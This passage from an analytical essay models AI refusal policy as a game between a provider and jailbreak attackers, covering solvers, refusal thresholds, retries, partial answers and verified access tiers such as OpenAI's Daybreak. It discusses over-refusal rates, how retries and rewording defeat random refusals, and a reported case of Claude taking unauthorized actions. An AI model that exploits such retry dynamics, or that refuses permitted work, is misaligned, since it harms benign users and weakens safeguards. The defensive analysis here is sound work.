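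Without payments or randomisation, hidden follower types don't make the best commitment hard to compute. For each of its actions, the leader can work out how each type would respond and average the results. A provider could do the same if it picked one of a few complete policies outright, but giving up randomisation would raise its loss in the framing game from 15.625 to 25.

### Security games and simultaneous play

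The framing game resembles a security game with one guard and two targets, and security games have much more structure than the party puzzle. Even so, Conitzer's note on open problems, posted in October 2026, reports a proof, joint with three colleagues, that computing the defender's best commitment is NP-hard even in simple Bayesian security games. Unlike those games, jailbreak games allow the defender's payoff to depend on who attacked, so they include simple Bayesian security games as special cases and are at least as hard.

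For simultaneous play, it is still not known whether a Bayes–Nash equilibrium of a simple security game can always be found in polynomial time. Conitzer and colleagues have an algorithm that finds one and seems fast, but they can't prove a polynomial bound on its running time. Conitzer first prepared a note on the problem for a research programme in 2015, so it has been open for more than a decade.

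The pattern is surprising because it seems to reverse what happens in ordinary two-player games written out as a table. In those games, linear programming finds the best commitment, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for computing a Nash equilibrium.

A provider shouldn't switch to simultaneous play just because it may be easier to compute. In the framing game, the Bayes–Nash equilibrium also has $x = 0.625$, but about 36% of criminals use A instead of all of them using B. As in the refusal example, the defender loses more without a commitment (17.9 instead of 15.6).

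### DOBSS, the solver behind the airport patrols

The Los Angeles airport police needed to compute a commitment despite the hardness theorem, and their ARMOR system used an algorithm called DOBSS to do it. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) introduced DOBSS. The algorithm replaces the huge list of linear programs with one mixed-integer program, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

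Each type $k$ gets a switch $q^k_j$ for each action $j$, equal to 1 if the type plays that action and 0 if not. Let $p_k$ be the share of type $k$, let $v_k$ be the highest payoff that type can get, and let $M$ be a very large number. The program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,\,q,\,v}\quad & \sum_k \sum_i \sum_j p_k\, R^k_{ij}\, x_i\, q^k_j \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0, \\
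& \sum_j q^k_j = 1, \qquad q^k_j \in \{0,1\}, \\
& 0 \ \le\ v_k - \sum_i C^k_{ij}\, x_i \ \le\ (1-q^k_j)\,M .
\end{aligned}$$

The objective is the defender's payoff averaged over the types. The constraints on $q$ make each type choose exactly one action, and the last line makes that action a best response. Its left inequality ensures that no action gives type $k$ a payoff above $v_k$. The right-hand side is zero when $q^k_j$ is 1, so action $j$ must give exactly $v_k$, and when $q^k_j$ is 0 it is too large to have any effect.

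The objective multiplies $x_i$ by $q^k_j$, and a linear program can't contain products of variables. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore replace each product with a new variable and add constraints that make the new variables behave like the products. Standard software can then solve the program.

Earlier methods merged all the types into one imaginary follower, with each action listing what every type would do. With ten types and 20 actions, this follower has 10 trillion actions, whereas DOBSS needs only 200 switches. Paruchuri and colleagues prove that keeping the types separate doesn't change the answer, because each type chooses its best response without regard to the others. But in the worst case the software must still try every setting of the switches, so the running time can grow exponentially.

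The tests of DOBSS used games in which a robot patrols houses and the robbers come in several types. With two houses and 14 types, two older methods took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than a tenth of a second. With four houses, the older methods couldn't get past five types within half an hour, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under 400 seconds. With seven houses and more than eight types, DOBSS rarely finished within half an hour. The tests ran on a desktop computer with a Pentium 4 processor, and the same games would run much faster today. But each added type multiplies the work, so faster hardware makes it possible to handle only a few more types.

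In the experiments on four-house games, the patroller's payoff was almost 8% lower in the best Bayes–Nash equilibrium than under the best commitment.

Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) later used DOBSS in *EI-MTD* to decide how often each of several small image classifiers should handle a request, so that attackers couldn't tailor their altered images to a single classifier.

### Ruling out combinations early

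Later algorithms use branch and bound, a search that discards whole groups of combinations once it shows that none of them can be the best. *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe, 2011) first solves smaller games with only one or a few types. If no commitment can make a type play some action when it is the only type, none can when there are other types, so the search can drop every combination in which that type plays that action. With five types and ten actions each, removing two actions per type cuts the number of combinations from 100,000 to 32,768.

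The small games also limit how well each combination can do. In the framing game, the defender loses at least 37.5 to a criminal who uses A and 25 to one who uses B. It loses at least 6.7 to a researcher who uses A and 3.3 to one who uses B. Since the types are equally common, averaging these numbers gives a minimum loss for each combination:

| Criminals use | Researchers use | Minimum loss from the small games | Actual lowest loss |
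| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | B | 14.2 | 15.625 |
| B | A | 15.8 | impossible |
| A | B | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| A | A | 22.1 | 36.7 |

The search starts with the most promising combination, in which both types use B, and finds a loss of 15.625. Every other combination gives a loss of at least 15.8, so the search can stop. This saves no work with two types, because solving the small games already took four programs. With ten types and 20 actions, the small games would take 200 programs, which is very little work if they rule out most of the 10 trillion combinations.

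Jain and colleagues report that DOBSS and its predecessors fail beyond ten types when players have 20 actions, and that their algorithm, HBGS, can handle 50 types. Stopping the search once its best policy is provably close to optimal makes HBGS much faster still and reduces the payoff by only 1–2% in practice. The general limit of $1/K$ on approximation concerns the worst possible games, so it doesn't contradict this result.

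Yin and Tambe (2012) found in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty* that HBGS and the older methods all stalled at around 50 types, even with only five actions per player. Their algorithm, HUNTER, gets tighter bounds from a relaxed version of the game, in which the defender's payoff against each type can be an average over several commitments, provided those commitments average out to the one the defender actually plays. The relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program, whose answer can be higher than the defender's true best payoff but never lower.

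In Yin and Tambe's two-type example, the relaxed program gives an upper bound of 0.560 on what any commitment can earn, and its solution earns 0.506 in the real game. HUNTER then splits the problem into two cases, one for each possible response of one type. The upper bounds for these cases are 0.5 and 0.506, so the commitment already found is optimal.

Yin and Tambe report that HUNTER is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. It can also handle payoffs that the defender knows only as a probability distribution, by drawing possible values at random and treating each draw as another attacker type. A provider that thought a jailbreak was worth between $50 and $500 to a fraudster could use this approach, although a good approximation may need many draws.

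### Policies with only a few levers

The number of types matters much less when the defender controls only a few variables. In the framing game, the two types' switching points divide the line from $x=0$ to $x=1$ into three intervals, so only three of the four combinations of responses can occur.

The same reasoning works for bigger games. If there are ten types with 20 actions each, every type has 190 pairs of actions, which makes 1,900 pairs in total. Each pair has at most one point where the type is indifferent between the two actions, so these points cut the line into at most 1,901 intervals. The defender therefore needs to solve at most 1,901 small programs instead of 10 trillion.

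With two levers, the policies fill an area, and up to 1,900 straight lines divide it into at most about 1.8 million regions. With three levers, there can be about 1.1 billion. Personnat and colleagues prove that, in general, for any fixed number of leader actions, the number of regions grows only as a power of the number of types. They also show how to list the regions efficiently by moving from each one to neighbours where one type has changed one response. This result doesn't cover the party puzzle, because every new guest adds a leader action.

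Information about the attacker can also make the problem easier. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies a leader who sees some context before each round and can learn to predict the follower's type from it. The paper points out that the leader can then solve the one-type problem for the predicted type, which takes only a few linear programs. A provider might predict types from an account's history. But this method treats every prediction as correct, which would be risky when a criminal can look like a shopkeeper.

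### When the difficulty matters for refusal policies

Suppose a provider sets a separate refusal probability for each of 500 kinds of request, and each attacker cares about only one kind. The provider can then solve the problem for each kind separately. If ten attacker types might send each kind of request, and each type either tries or gives up, every problem has at most 11 intervals of refusal probability. Each interval requires one easy program, so there are at most 5,500 programs in all.

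The problems become linked if attackers can switch between kinds of request, or if all kinds share a limited resource such as a careful checker or a team of investigators. The provider then has to set all its levers together, and computational hardness becomes a concern. Even so, a provider that groups its attackers into five or ten types and its levers into a few dozen could probably get an exact or nearly exact answer from existing algorithms. The provider is unlikely to have good enough data to describe 50 types anyway.

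Errors in the payoffs are likely to do more damage than an imperfect solver. Suppose criminals in the framing game gain 12 from a success with A instead of 10. They would keep using A until the defender covered it two thirds of the time, so a defender that covered it 62.5% of the time would lose 21.9, when it could have lost 16.7. Covering A 70% of the time would lose 17.5 whether the gain was 10 or 12, and would keep criminals on B as long as A was worth less than 14 to them. A provider would probably gain more from this safety margin than from closing a 1–2% gap in the computation.

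All these methods also need a complete list of the attackers' actions. People keep inventing new ways to disguise a request, and a solver can't account for one that is missing from the payoff table. A language model's refusal policy also depends on billions of adjustable numbers, far too many for any of these algorithms. Developers set those numbers by gradient training, which improves the model in small steps without any guarantee of reaching the best commitment. A provider could still solve a simplified game exactly and check whether its trained model does at least as well against the same attackers.

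## What the best refusal policy looks like

### When users don't react to refusals

If people send the same requests whatever the model does, the earlier comparison of harm and benefit implies that the best policy is to refuse everybody when the share of senders who mean harm, $q$, is above $b/(b+h)$, and otherwise to answer everybody. For the criminals in the running example, the harm $h$ is 500 times the benefit $b$ of an ordinary answer, so the cutoff is one in 501.

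A provider can do better if a classifier gives each message a score $s$ for how suspicious it looks. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the sender means harm:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid s)}{P(\text{benign}\mid s)} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{P(s\mid\text{harmful})}{P(s\mid\text{benign})}.$$

The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more common the score is among harmful senders than among benign ones. The provider should refuse when the odds on the left exceed $b/h$.

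In the running example, there are ten criminals for every 1,000 benign users, so the odds that a user is a criminal start at 1 to 100 (leaving out curious users and researchers). Refusing is better than answering once those odds exceed 1 to 500. Without a classifier, the provider should therefore refuse everybody. With a classifier, it should answer any message whose score is at least five times as common among benign users as among criminals. If a detector flags 95% of criminals and 1% of benign users, unflagged messages meet this threshold, because a benign user is about 20 times as likely as a criminal to go unflagged. Refusing only flagged messages would lose about 260 a day (10 in helpfulness and 250 in harm), compared with 1,000 for refusing everybody.

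The cutoff has to suit the model. *RISA* (2026), which proposes a way to correct models' refusals, reports that no single hand-picked refusal threshold works for every model. It also reports that a higher threshold slightly reduces over-refusal but can make a model less safe. Models also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from benign ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.7% across 21 models, with almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. If the models differed only in their cutoffs, those that refused more benign requests should have complied with fewer harmful ones.

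A user's stated purpose is weak evidence of intent. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the framework by Linder and colleagues, describes how three leading models refused a request with one stated purpose but complied with a request for identical actions with another. Once attackers know which purpose works, they can claim it, and its likelihood ratio moves towards 1. An open admission of bad intent is much stronger evidence because few benign users would write one, but it identifies only careless attackers.

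Irregular also gives an example of a very restrictive policy, which permits only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. The threshold rule would allow a riskier request if enough legitimate users needed the answer. Irregular concedes that the restrictive policy would probably block many useful requests from people defending their systems.

### Imagining everyone who might ask

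Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes an informal version of the threshold rule in its discussion of avoiding harm. Claude can imagine "all the people plausibly sending this message" and look for the best response to all of them.

Under the threshold rule, declining a task because one user in 1,000 could use it for harm makes sense only if the harm is about 1,000 times the benefit to a benign user. If only one user in a million could, the harm must be about a million times the benefit. These ratios may have to be higher, because Anthropic refers to users who *could* do harm. If only a tenth of them would, each must do ten times as much harm to justify the same refusal.

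Anthropic also wants Claude to help with some tasks even if most of the people asking mean harm. If 60% of them did, helping would be right only if the harm from each malicious request were less than two thirds of the benefit from each legitimate one.

But the constitution considers Claude's character as well as harms and benefits. Anthropic wants Claude to hesitate over a request for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could find them elsewhere, because giving them out freely would be out of character. Under the formula, the model should usually answer such a request, because instructions that are easy to find add little harm and $h$ would be small.

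Anthropic adds that Claude need not act as the last line of defence, since other safeguards exist. If those safeguards would stop 90% of the harm from an answer, $h$ in the formula falls by 90%, and a cutoff of one in 1,000 rises to about one in 100.

A more important limitation is that the exercise assumes the refusal policy doesn't affect who sends requests. This is reasonable for a question about household chemicals, because few people would change their plans after hearing that a model answers it. But if a model reliably helped with fraud, more fraudsters would use it.

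### How attackers' reactions change the policy

In the running example, refusing 80% of the time keeps the criminals away and loses the provider 720 a day. A defender that counted only harm, as in Han and Zhu's game, would have no reason to stop at 80%. It would get the highest possible payoff from any refusal probability that keeps all the attackers away. Refusing everybody would be the safest choice, because it also prevents harm if some attackers try regardless. The provider would then lose 1,000 a day in helpfulness, but its payoff would not include that loss.

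The best policy also depends on how much harm a criminal does. The table compares the best policy with that of a provider that applies the threshold rule to the full set of attackers and ignores how they react.

| Harm per criminal success | Policy ignoring reactions | Daily loss | Best policy | Daily loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | answer everybody | 600 | answer everybody | 600 |
| 100 | answer everybody | 800 | refuse 80% | 720 |
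| 150 | refuse everybody | 1,000 | refuse 80% | 720 |
| 500 | refuse everybody | 1,000 | refuse 80% | 720 |

If the harm is below 92, answering everybody is best. At 92, the best refusal probability jumps from 0 to 80%. Between 92 and 120, a provider that expects criminals to react should be stricter than one that doesn't, because its refusals prevent attempts as well as successes. Above 120, it should be more lenient than the other provider, because refusing more than 80% of the time deters no more criminals.

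With the harm back at 500, the provider should refuse 80% of the time whether there are two criminals a day or 200. It should answer everybody only if there are fewer than two. If there could be either one criminal or ten, the provider would have to be about 91% sure that there was only one before answering everybody became the better choice.

The best policy also depends on the number of benign users. If there were more than 6,100 a day instead of 1,000, refusing 80% of them would hurt the provider more than all the attackers could, so the provider should answer everybody.

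According to the same calculation, the provider should still refuse only 80% of the time if each criminal success did 50,000 units of harm. That would be reckless, because a single criminal who tried anyway would do 10,000 units of harm on average, far more than the provider would lose by refusing everybody. For harms of this size, the provider would need to be extremely confident that refusals deter every criminal.

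### Leaving a margin

Even with ordinary harms, refusing exactly 80% of the time is risky, because at a slightly lower rate all ten criminals would try and the provider's loss would rise by about 1,000. Refusing 85% of the time would add only 70 a day to the loss, so it is worthwhile if there is more than a 7% chance that the criminals' true threshold lies between 80% and 85%. It would also protect the provider if it has underestimated a criminal's gain by up to a third.

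Criminals may also misjudge the refusal probability. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies followers who estimate the leader's strategy from a limited number of observations. Suppose the model refuses exactly 80% of the time, and each criminal has seen the results of 100 requests. About 44% of criminals will have seen fewer than 80 refusals and will decide to try. The provider then loses about 1,160 a day, which is worse than refusing everybody.

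More observations don't solve the problem, because even a criminal who has seen a million results has nearly an even chance of having seen slightly too few refusals. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this shortfall persists when a leader mixes two actions and its payoff jumps where the follower switches. Zero-sum games have no such jump, because whenever the attacker is indifferent between two actions, so is the defender.

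Their solution is to move the commitment slightly past the switching point, by a smaller margin when followers see more. If the model refused 85% of the time, only about 7% of the criminals would see fewer than 80 refusals in 100 requests, and the provider would lose about 840.

Attackers can also know the odds and still choose badly. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, use a model called quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but not always. For an attacker with gain $g$ and cost $c$ who can either try or give up, it gives

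$$P(\text{try}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,[(1-r)g-c]}}.$$

The larger $\lambda$ is, the more reliably the attacker picks the better option. When the two options are equally good, the attacker tries half the time, whatever $\lambda$ is. At a refusal probability of 80%, five criminals would therefore try, and the provider would lose 1,220.

The usual remedy for ties, moving slightly past the threshold, doesn't work against attackers who make mistakes. With $\lambda = 2$, a criminal who expects to lose 1 by trying still tries 12% of the time. If the model refused 81% of requests, between four and five of the ten criminals would try. Assuming that curious users and researchers make no mistakes, the best refusal probability would be just under 90%, with a loss of about 920, which is only slightly better than refusing everybody.

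Rahman and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of computer networks protected by decoys. A defender that planned for imperfect attackers did better than one that planned for perfect ones in all 144 scenarios in which it had misjudged the attacker, with gains of 46% to 175%. The results show that in such games the precaution reduces the defender's performance little, if at all. Because the attackers were simulated, the results don't show how often real attackers make mistakes.

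### Attackers who try again

So far, each attacker has had only one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, a formula given by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

If every retry costs as much as the first attempt, the thresholds don't change, and an 80% refusal rate still deters the criminals. Researchers would need five attempts on average, spending 5 to gain 10, so all 20 keep trying until they succeed. Their reports are worth 400 in total, and the provider's loss falls from 720 to 400.

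But refusals that don't deter an attacker now only delay the harm. If the model refused 79% of the time, all ten criminals would eventually succeed, and the provider would lose 5,390, which is more than the 4,800 it would lose by answering everybody. The provider now loses about 5,000 by missing the threshold, but only 50 more by refusing 85% of the time instead of 80%, so the extra five percentage points are worthwhile even if the chance of needing them is only 1%.

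If retrying doesn't lower an attacker's payoff, a criminal loses 2 once and eventually gains 10, however rarely the model answers. No refusal probability below 1 deters anyone, and the best policy is to refuse everybody.

Real attackers are probably somewhere in between. If a retry takes a tenth as much effort as the first attempt, the refusal rate needed to deter criminals rises from 80% to about 98%, and almost no benign users get an answer. Sending the same message again takes seconds, so random refusal is unlikely to deter many people unless the provider makes retrying harder.

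The provider could lower the refusal rate needed to deter criminals by suspending accounts. Suppose each refusal carries a 10% chance of suspension, and a criminal values an account at 20. If each criminal makes one attempt, the required refusal rate drops from 80% to 67%. The provider could then refuse 133 fewer benign users a day, but it would suspend about 67 of those it still refused. This is worthwhile only if losing an account harms a benign user less than losing about three answers, which seems unlikely.

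Larsen found that resending a request to current models is most likely to change the response where the boundary of harm is unclear. In one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 tries got the same kind of response. The figure was 22% for hacking requests and zero for self-harm.

### Fixing the outcome for each account

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that an attacker's chance of success over many attempts depends on how closely the attempts are related. A provider could therefore make a single random draw for each account and kind of request. For a given kind of request, about 80% of accounts would always get a refusal and 20% would always get an answer, so a refused user would gain nothing by asking again.

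A hash function can do this by turning an account name into a number that looks random but never changes. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) analyses this method as a way to turn any random yes-or-no rule into a fixed one.

The same draw has to apply to every request of the same kind, because otherwise an attacker could get a new draw by changing a few words. Current models are vulnerable to rewording. *OpenSafeIntent* tested a set of five wordings for each dual-use request, and on average about a quarter of the sets got both safe and unsafe responses.

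Attackers can also open new accounts, so a retry costs as much as a new account. A criminal whose account always receives answers can keep using it. Someone who wanted five answers, each worth 10 and costing 2 to request, would give up only if the model refused at least 95% of accounts. Randomly choosing a new set of accounts to refuse each month would limit this, but it would also give the refused criminals another chance.

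Fixed outcomes also hurt benign users. If the model makes a new draw for each request, a shopkeeper who asks repeatedly gets an answer about one time in five. If the outcome is fixed, four in five shopkeepers never get one and the rest always do. Wu and colleagues prove that hashing can treat similar people almost as differently as tossing a separate coin for each.

They also study a fairer method, in which the provider draws one random cutoff for everybody, so that people with the same score get the same result. This would ruin deterrence in the running example, where all senders have the same score because the provider can't tell them apart. The model would refuse everybody on 80% of draws and answer everybody on the other 20%. Once attackers learned the result, they would try only when they were sure to succeed. The provider would lose 1,760 a day on average.

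Wu and colleagues compromise by using a hash function that usually gives similar inputs the same number. This keeps the overall refusal rate close to its target with only a modest loss of fairness, but the provider has to decide which users count as similar.

Fairness is another argument for randomness. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) argues that a fixed boundary is easier to game and gives opposite results to people just on either side of it. If the boundary is random, those people have nearly equal chances. Still, an equal chance is little comfort to a shopkeeper who is refused while a competitor gets help with the same question. Letting legitimate users prove who they are would spare them these random refusals.

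### When a partial answer is better

A partial answer can deter criminals without randomness by making success worth less than the effort. In the running example, a criminal spends 2 on an attempt and gains 10 from a full answer. If the model never refused anyone but always gave a partial answer worth slightly less than 2 to a criminal, criminals would not try.

Suppose the provider can choose between two partial answers. The cautious one keeps 60% of the benefit to benign users and just under 20% of the gain to criminals. The generous one keeps 80% of the benefit and 30% of the gain. Assume researchers learn nothing worth reporting from either, and harm is proportional to the criminals' gain.

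| Policy | Criminals' expected gain per attempt | Benefit kept by benign users | Daily loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Full answer 20% of the time, otherwise refuse | 2 | 20% | 720 |
| Generous partial answer two thirds of the time, otherwise refuse | 2 | 53% | 467 |
| Always give the cautious partial answer | just under 2 | 60% | 400 |
| Always give the generous partial answer | 3 | 80% | 1,700 |

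The generous answer is worth 3 to a criminal, so giving it every time would attract all ten criminals. The cautious answer is the best policy here, and it also treats identical users alike. Asking again doesn't help an attacker unless follow-up questions can get the information the cautious answer leaves out.

A partial answer deters attackers only if it removes more of what they gain than of what benign users need. An attacker's gain can differ from the harm to others, so leaving out the details that make a fraud quick and profitable might deter most fraudsters, even if a determined one could still do nearly as much damage.

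OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers that stay within its safety rules, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information. In response to the technical question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers and offered safety standards, a list of questions for suppliers and a circuit template without values.

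Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe partial answers, to isolate the effect of the training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the partial-answer model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. The reviewers also judged the partial-answer model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated the two models about equally safe and the partial-answer model about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

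This is good evidence that partial answers can help benign users without making a model less safe. But the researchers graded answers to a fixed set of prompts, so the results don't show how many attackers would give up, or how much they could get by asking follow-up questions.

Some partial answers may hardly reduce the harm. Across the 20 models in *OpenSafeIntent*, an AI grader judged 58% of high-level answers to dual-use requests unsafe, and 52% of direct answers. When models gave concrete help with a safer task instead, only 19% of their answers were judged unsafe. Models may choose high-level answers for the riskiest requests, which would make those answers look worse than they are. Even so, vagueness alone doesn't seem to make an answer safe. A model that helps the shopkeeper rearrange the shelves probably helps a thief less than one that outlines common shoplifting methods.

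Some requests have no good partial answer. A security tester and a criminal may both need a program that breaks into a particular system, and an incomplete one may be useless to both. The provider then has to choose between refusing and helping fully, unless it can find out which of them is asking.

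## Letting legitimate users prove who they are

### When two people send the same words

If a shopkeeper and a thief type the same question, a model that reads only the question can't tell them apart. La Malfa and colleagues work out the consequences for what they call ambiguous requests, which are harmless on their own but can come at the end of two different conversations. In one, a benign user gets something useful from an answer and nothing from a refusal. In the other, an answer completes a harmful plan and a refusal stops it.

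Theorem 4.1 of their October 2026 paper is about a defender that sees only the latest message. If an ambiguous request exists, this defender can't guarantee both that the attacker always fails and that the benign user gets any help. The proof is short:

1. The defender sees the same message in both conversations, so it must answer with the same probability $p$ in both.
2. The attacker can write all the earlier messages in advance and send them whatever the model replies. The attack then succeeds with probability $p$.
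3. A guarantee of no failures therefore requires $p = 0$.
4. But then the benign user always gets a refusal, which is worth nothing.

Letting the defender see a few more messages doesn't solve the problem. The paper describes two conversations that differ only in their first message. Once that message is too far back for the defender to see, the same proof applies. A defender that remembers the whole conversation can sometimes be both safe and helpful, but the paper's proof of this assumes that benign users never need an answer when that answer could complete somebody's harmful plan. That assumption fails if a shopkeeper and a thief both open with the same question, so remembering the whole conversation wouldn't help in that case.

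The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a provider can still do well on average if criminals and benign users tend to write differently. When their requests are identical, the provider needs evidence beyond the text to tell them apart, such as an identity check. It can then answer verified people and refuse everyone else, so step 1 of the proof no longer holds. That step holds again if a thief gets a shopkeeper's credential, so verification can make failures rarer but can't guarantee to prevent them all.

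### A menu with two tiers

A provider that can't see people's types can offer a menu and let them sort themselves. Insurers do this by selling both a cheap policy that excludes small accidents and an expensive one that covers everything. Drivers who expect few accidents tend to choose the cheap policy. In the running example, the menu could have an ordinary tier that refuses 80% of requests, as before, and a verified tier that requires a credential and refuses nothing.

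People will verify if they gain more by changing tiers than they lose by getting the credential. The table is based on the assumption that a benign user gains 1 from an answer and loses nothing by asking.

| Type | Expected payoff in the ordinary tier | Payoff in the verified tier, before the credential | Most they would pay for a credential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Researchers | 1 | 9 | 8 |
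| Curious users | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Benign users | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

A credential must cost criminals at least 8 to keep them out of the verified tier, but cost researchers less than 8 to attract them. Charging everybody the same fee can't do both, and it would drive away benign users long before it deterred a criminal. The credential has to be harder for criminals to get than for other people. A letter from an employer might work, because a researcher at a security firm can ask for one, while a criminal would have to forge it or get hired.

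The figure of 8 is for a credential that works once. If a criminal could use it for 100 jailbreaks, it would be worth 800. Suppose the provider monitors verified accounts and has a 10% chance of catching each misuse and closing the account. A criminal can then expect about ten uses, so a credential has to cost at least 80 to keep criminals out. Better monitoring lowers that number, so the provider can make the initial check easier for everyone.

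No check will stop every criminal. Suppose half the benign users verify at a cost of 0.1 each, all the researchers verify, and 5% of criminals get through (one every two days). Curious users don't bother. The provider's daily loss becomes:

| | Ordinary tier only | With a verified tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing benign users | 800 | 400 |
| Benign users' cost of verifying | 0 | 50 |
| Criminals | 0 | 250 |
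| Researchers' reports | −80 | −400 |
| Total | 720 | 300 |

Each extra percentage point of criminals who get through adds 50 to the loss, so the tier is worth having until about 13% do.

The estimate of 400 for the researchers' contribution may be too optimistic. A tier without refusals leaves nothing to jailbreak, so the estimate depends on researchers using their access to find weaknesses elsewhere, for instance by asking the unrestricted model to invent attacks on the ordinary tier. If they reported nothing, the loss would be 700, and the tier would stop being worthwhile once about 5% of criminals got through. Curious users might also verify if the burden of doing so were only 0.1. If all 200 did, the loss would rise by 200.

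### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI has used a menu like this for security work since February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), restrictions meant to prevent harm had been hindering legitimate security work. Under the new programme, OpenAI's models would refuse verified users less often. Willison (2026) reports that users verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes.

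In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People who passed further checks could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI wanted to rely on objective criteria and automate the checks over time, because it didn't think it should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves".

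OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how the same request gets different answers at different levels of access. A user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, it writes the demonstration and the instructions. The user then asks to run the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool and tries it on a local test server.

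Each request is worded the same at both levels of access, so the difference comes from the access OpenAI has granted. A provider can escape the ambiguous-request theorem this way. OpenAI picked the examples, though, so they illustrate the policy but don't show how consistently the models follow it.

Many defenders were still running into refusals from leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded by dividing access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red adds more permissive models for people who attack systems with the owner's consent.

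OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of the tiers on advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Blue made little difference because it removes the filters around the model, but the model's own training still leads it to refuse. For advanced attacks, only Red comes close to the verified tier in the example. Blue may help much more with routine defensive work, which this test didn't cover. The test also didn't measure how many criminals get into either tier, and whether a tier is worth having depends largely on that number.

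By late November 2026, the help pages from OpenAI described the following levels:

| Access | Who can apply | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | No application needed | Normal safeguards and no specialised cyber models |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several general models, including GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
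| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | Access to OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model |

An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key (a small device for signing in). Approval isn't automatic, and a company can't buy it. Approved users must turn on the reduced refusals themselves, and they may not resell the access or build it into products for customers.

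OpenAI has reason to be strictest with GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used it to write working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Such a tool is extremely useful to Linux's maintainers and would be about as useful to attackers.

### Anthropic's narrower releases

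Anthropic initially gave far fewer people access to its strongest cyber model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was giving Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, because it considered the model too good at exploiting security flaws for a wide release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June, after becoming more confident in its safeguards.

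Suppose the provider in the running example makes such a narrow release, admitting only 40 of the 1,000 benign users to its verified tier, keeping every criminal out and still refusing 80% of everyone else's requests. The daily loss is 692, slightly less than the 720 without a verified tier and far more than the 300 with the broad one. But the broad tier lets in a criminal every two days, so the narrow tier is better once a criminal's success does more than about 1,300 units of harm instead of 500.

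Anthropic went further and gave the general public no access to Mythos Preview. That also makes sense if the harm is large enough, because it is then too risky for a provider to rely on criminals giving up after a few refusals.

The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted in September that both were releasing models to selected partners first. Shao describes Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which gives vetted users help that the company's public models might refuse, and Fairwind, a similar programme at Google. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

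A pause like this has the same effect as refusing everyone's requests to the new model. Benign users can still use the previous model, though, so they lose only the improvement. That loss is probably small for most everyday questions, but it could be large for someone trying to find flaws that the older model misses.

### Judging the person or the request

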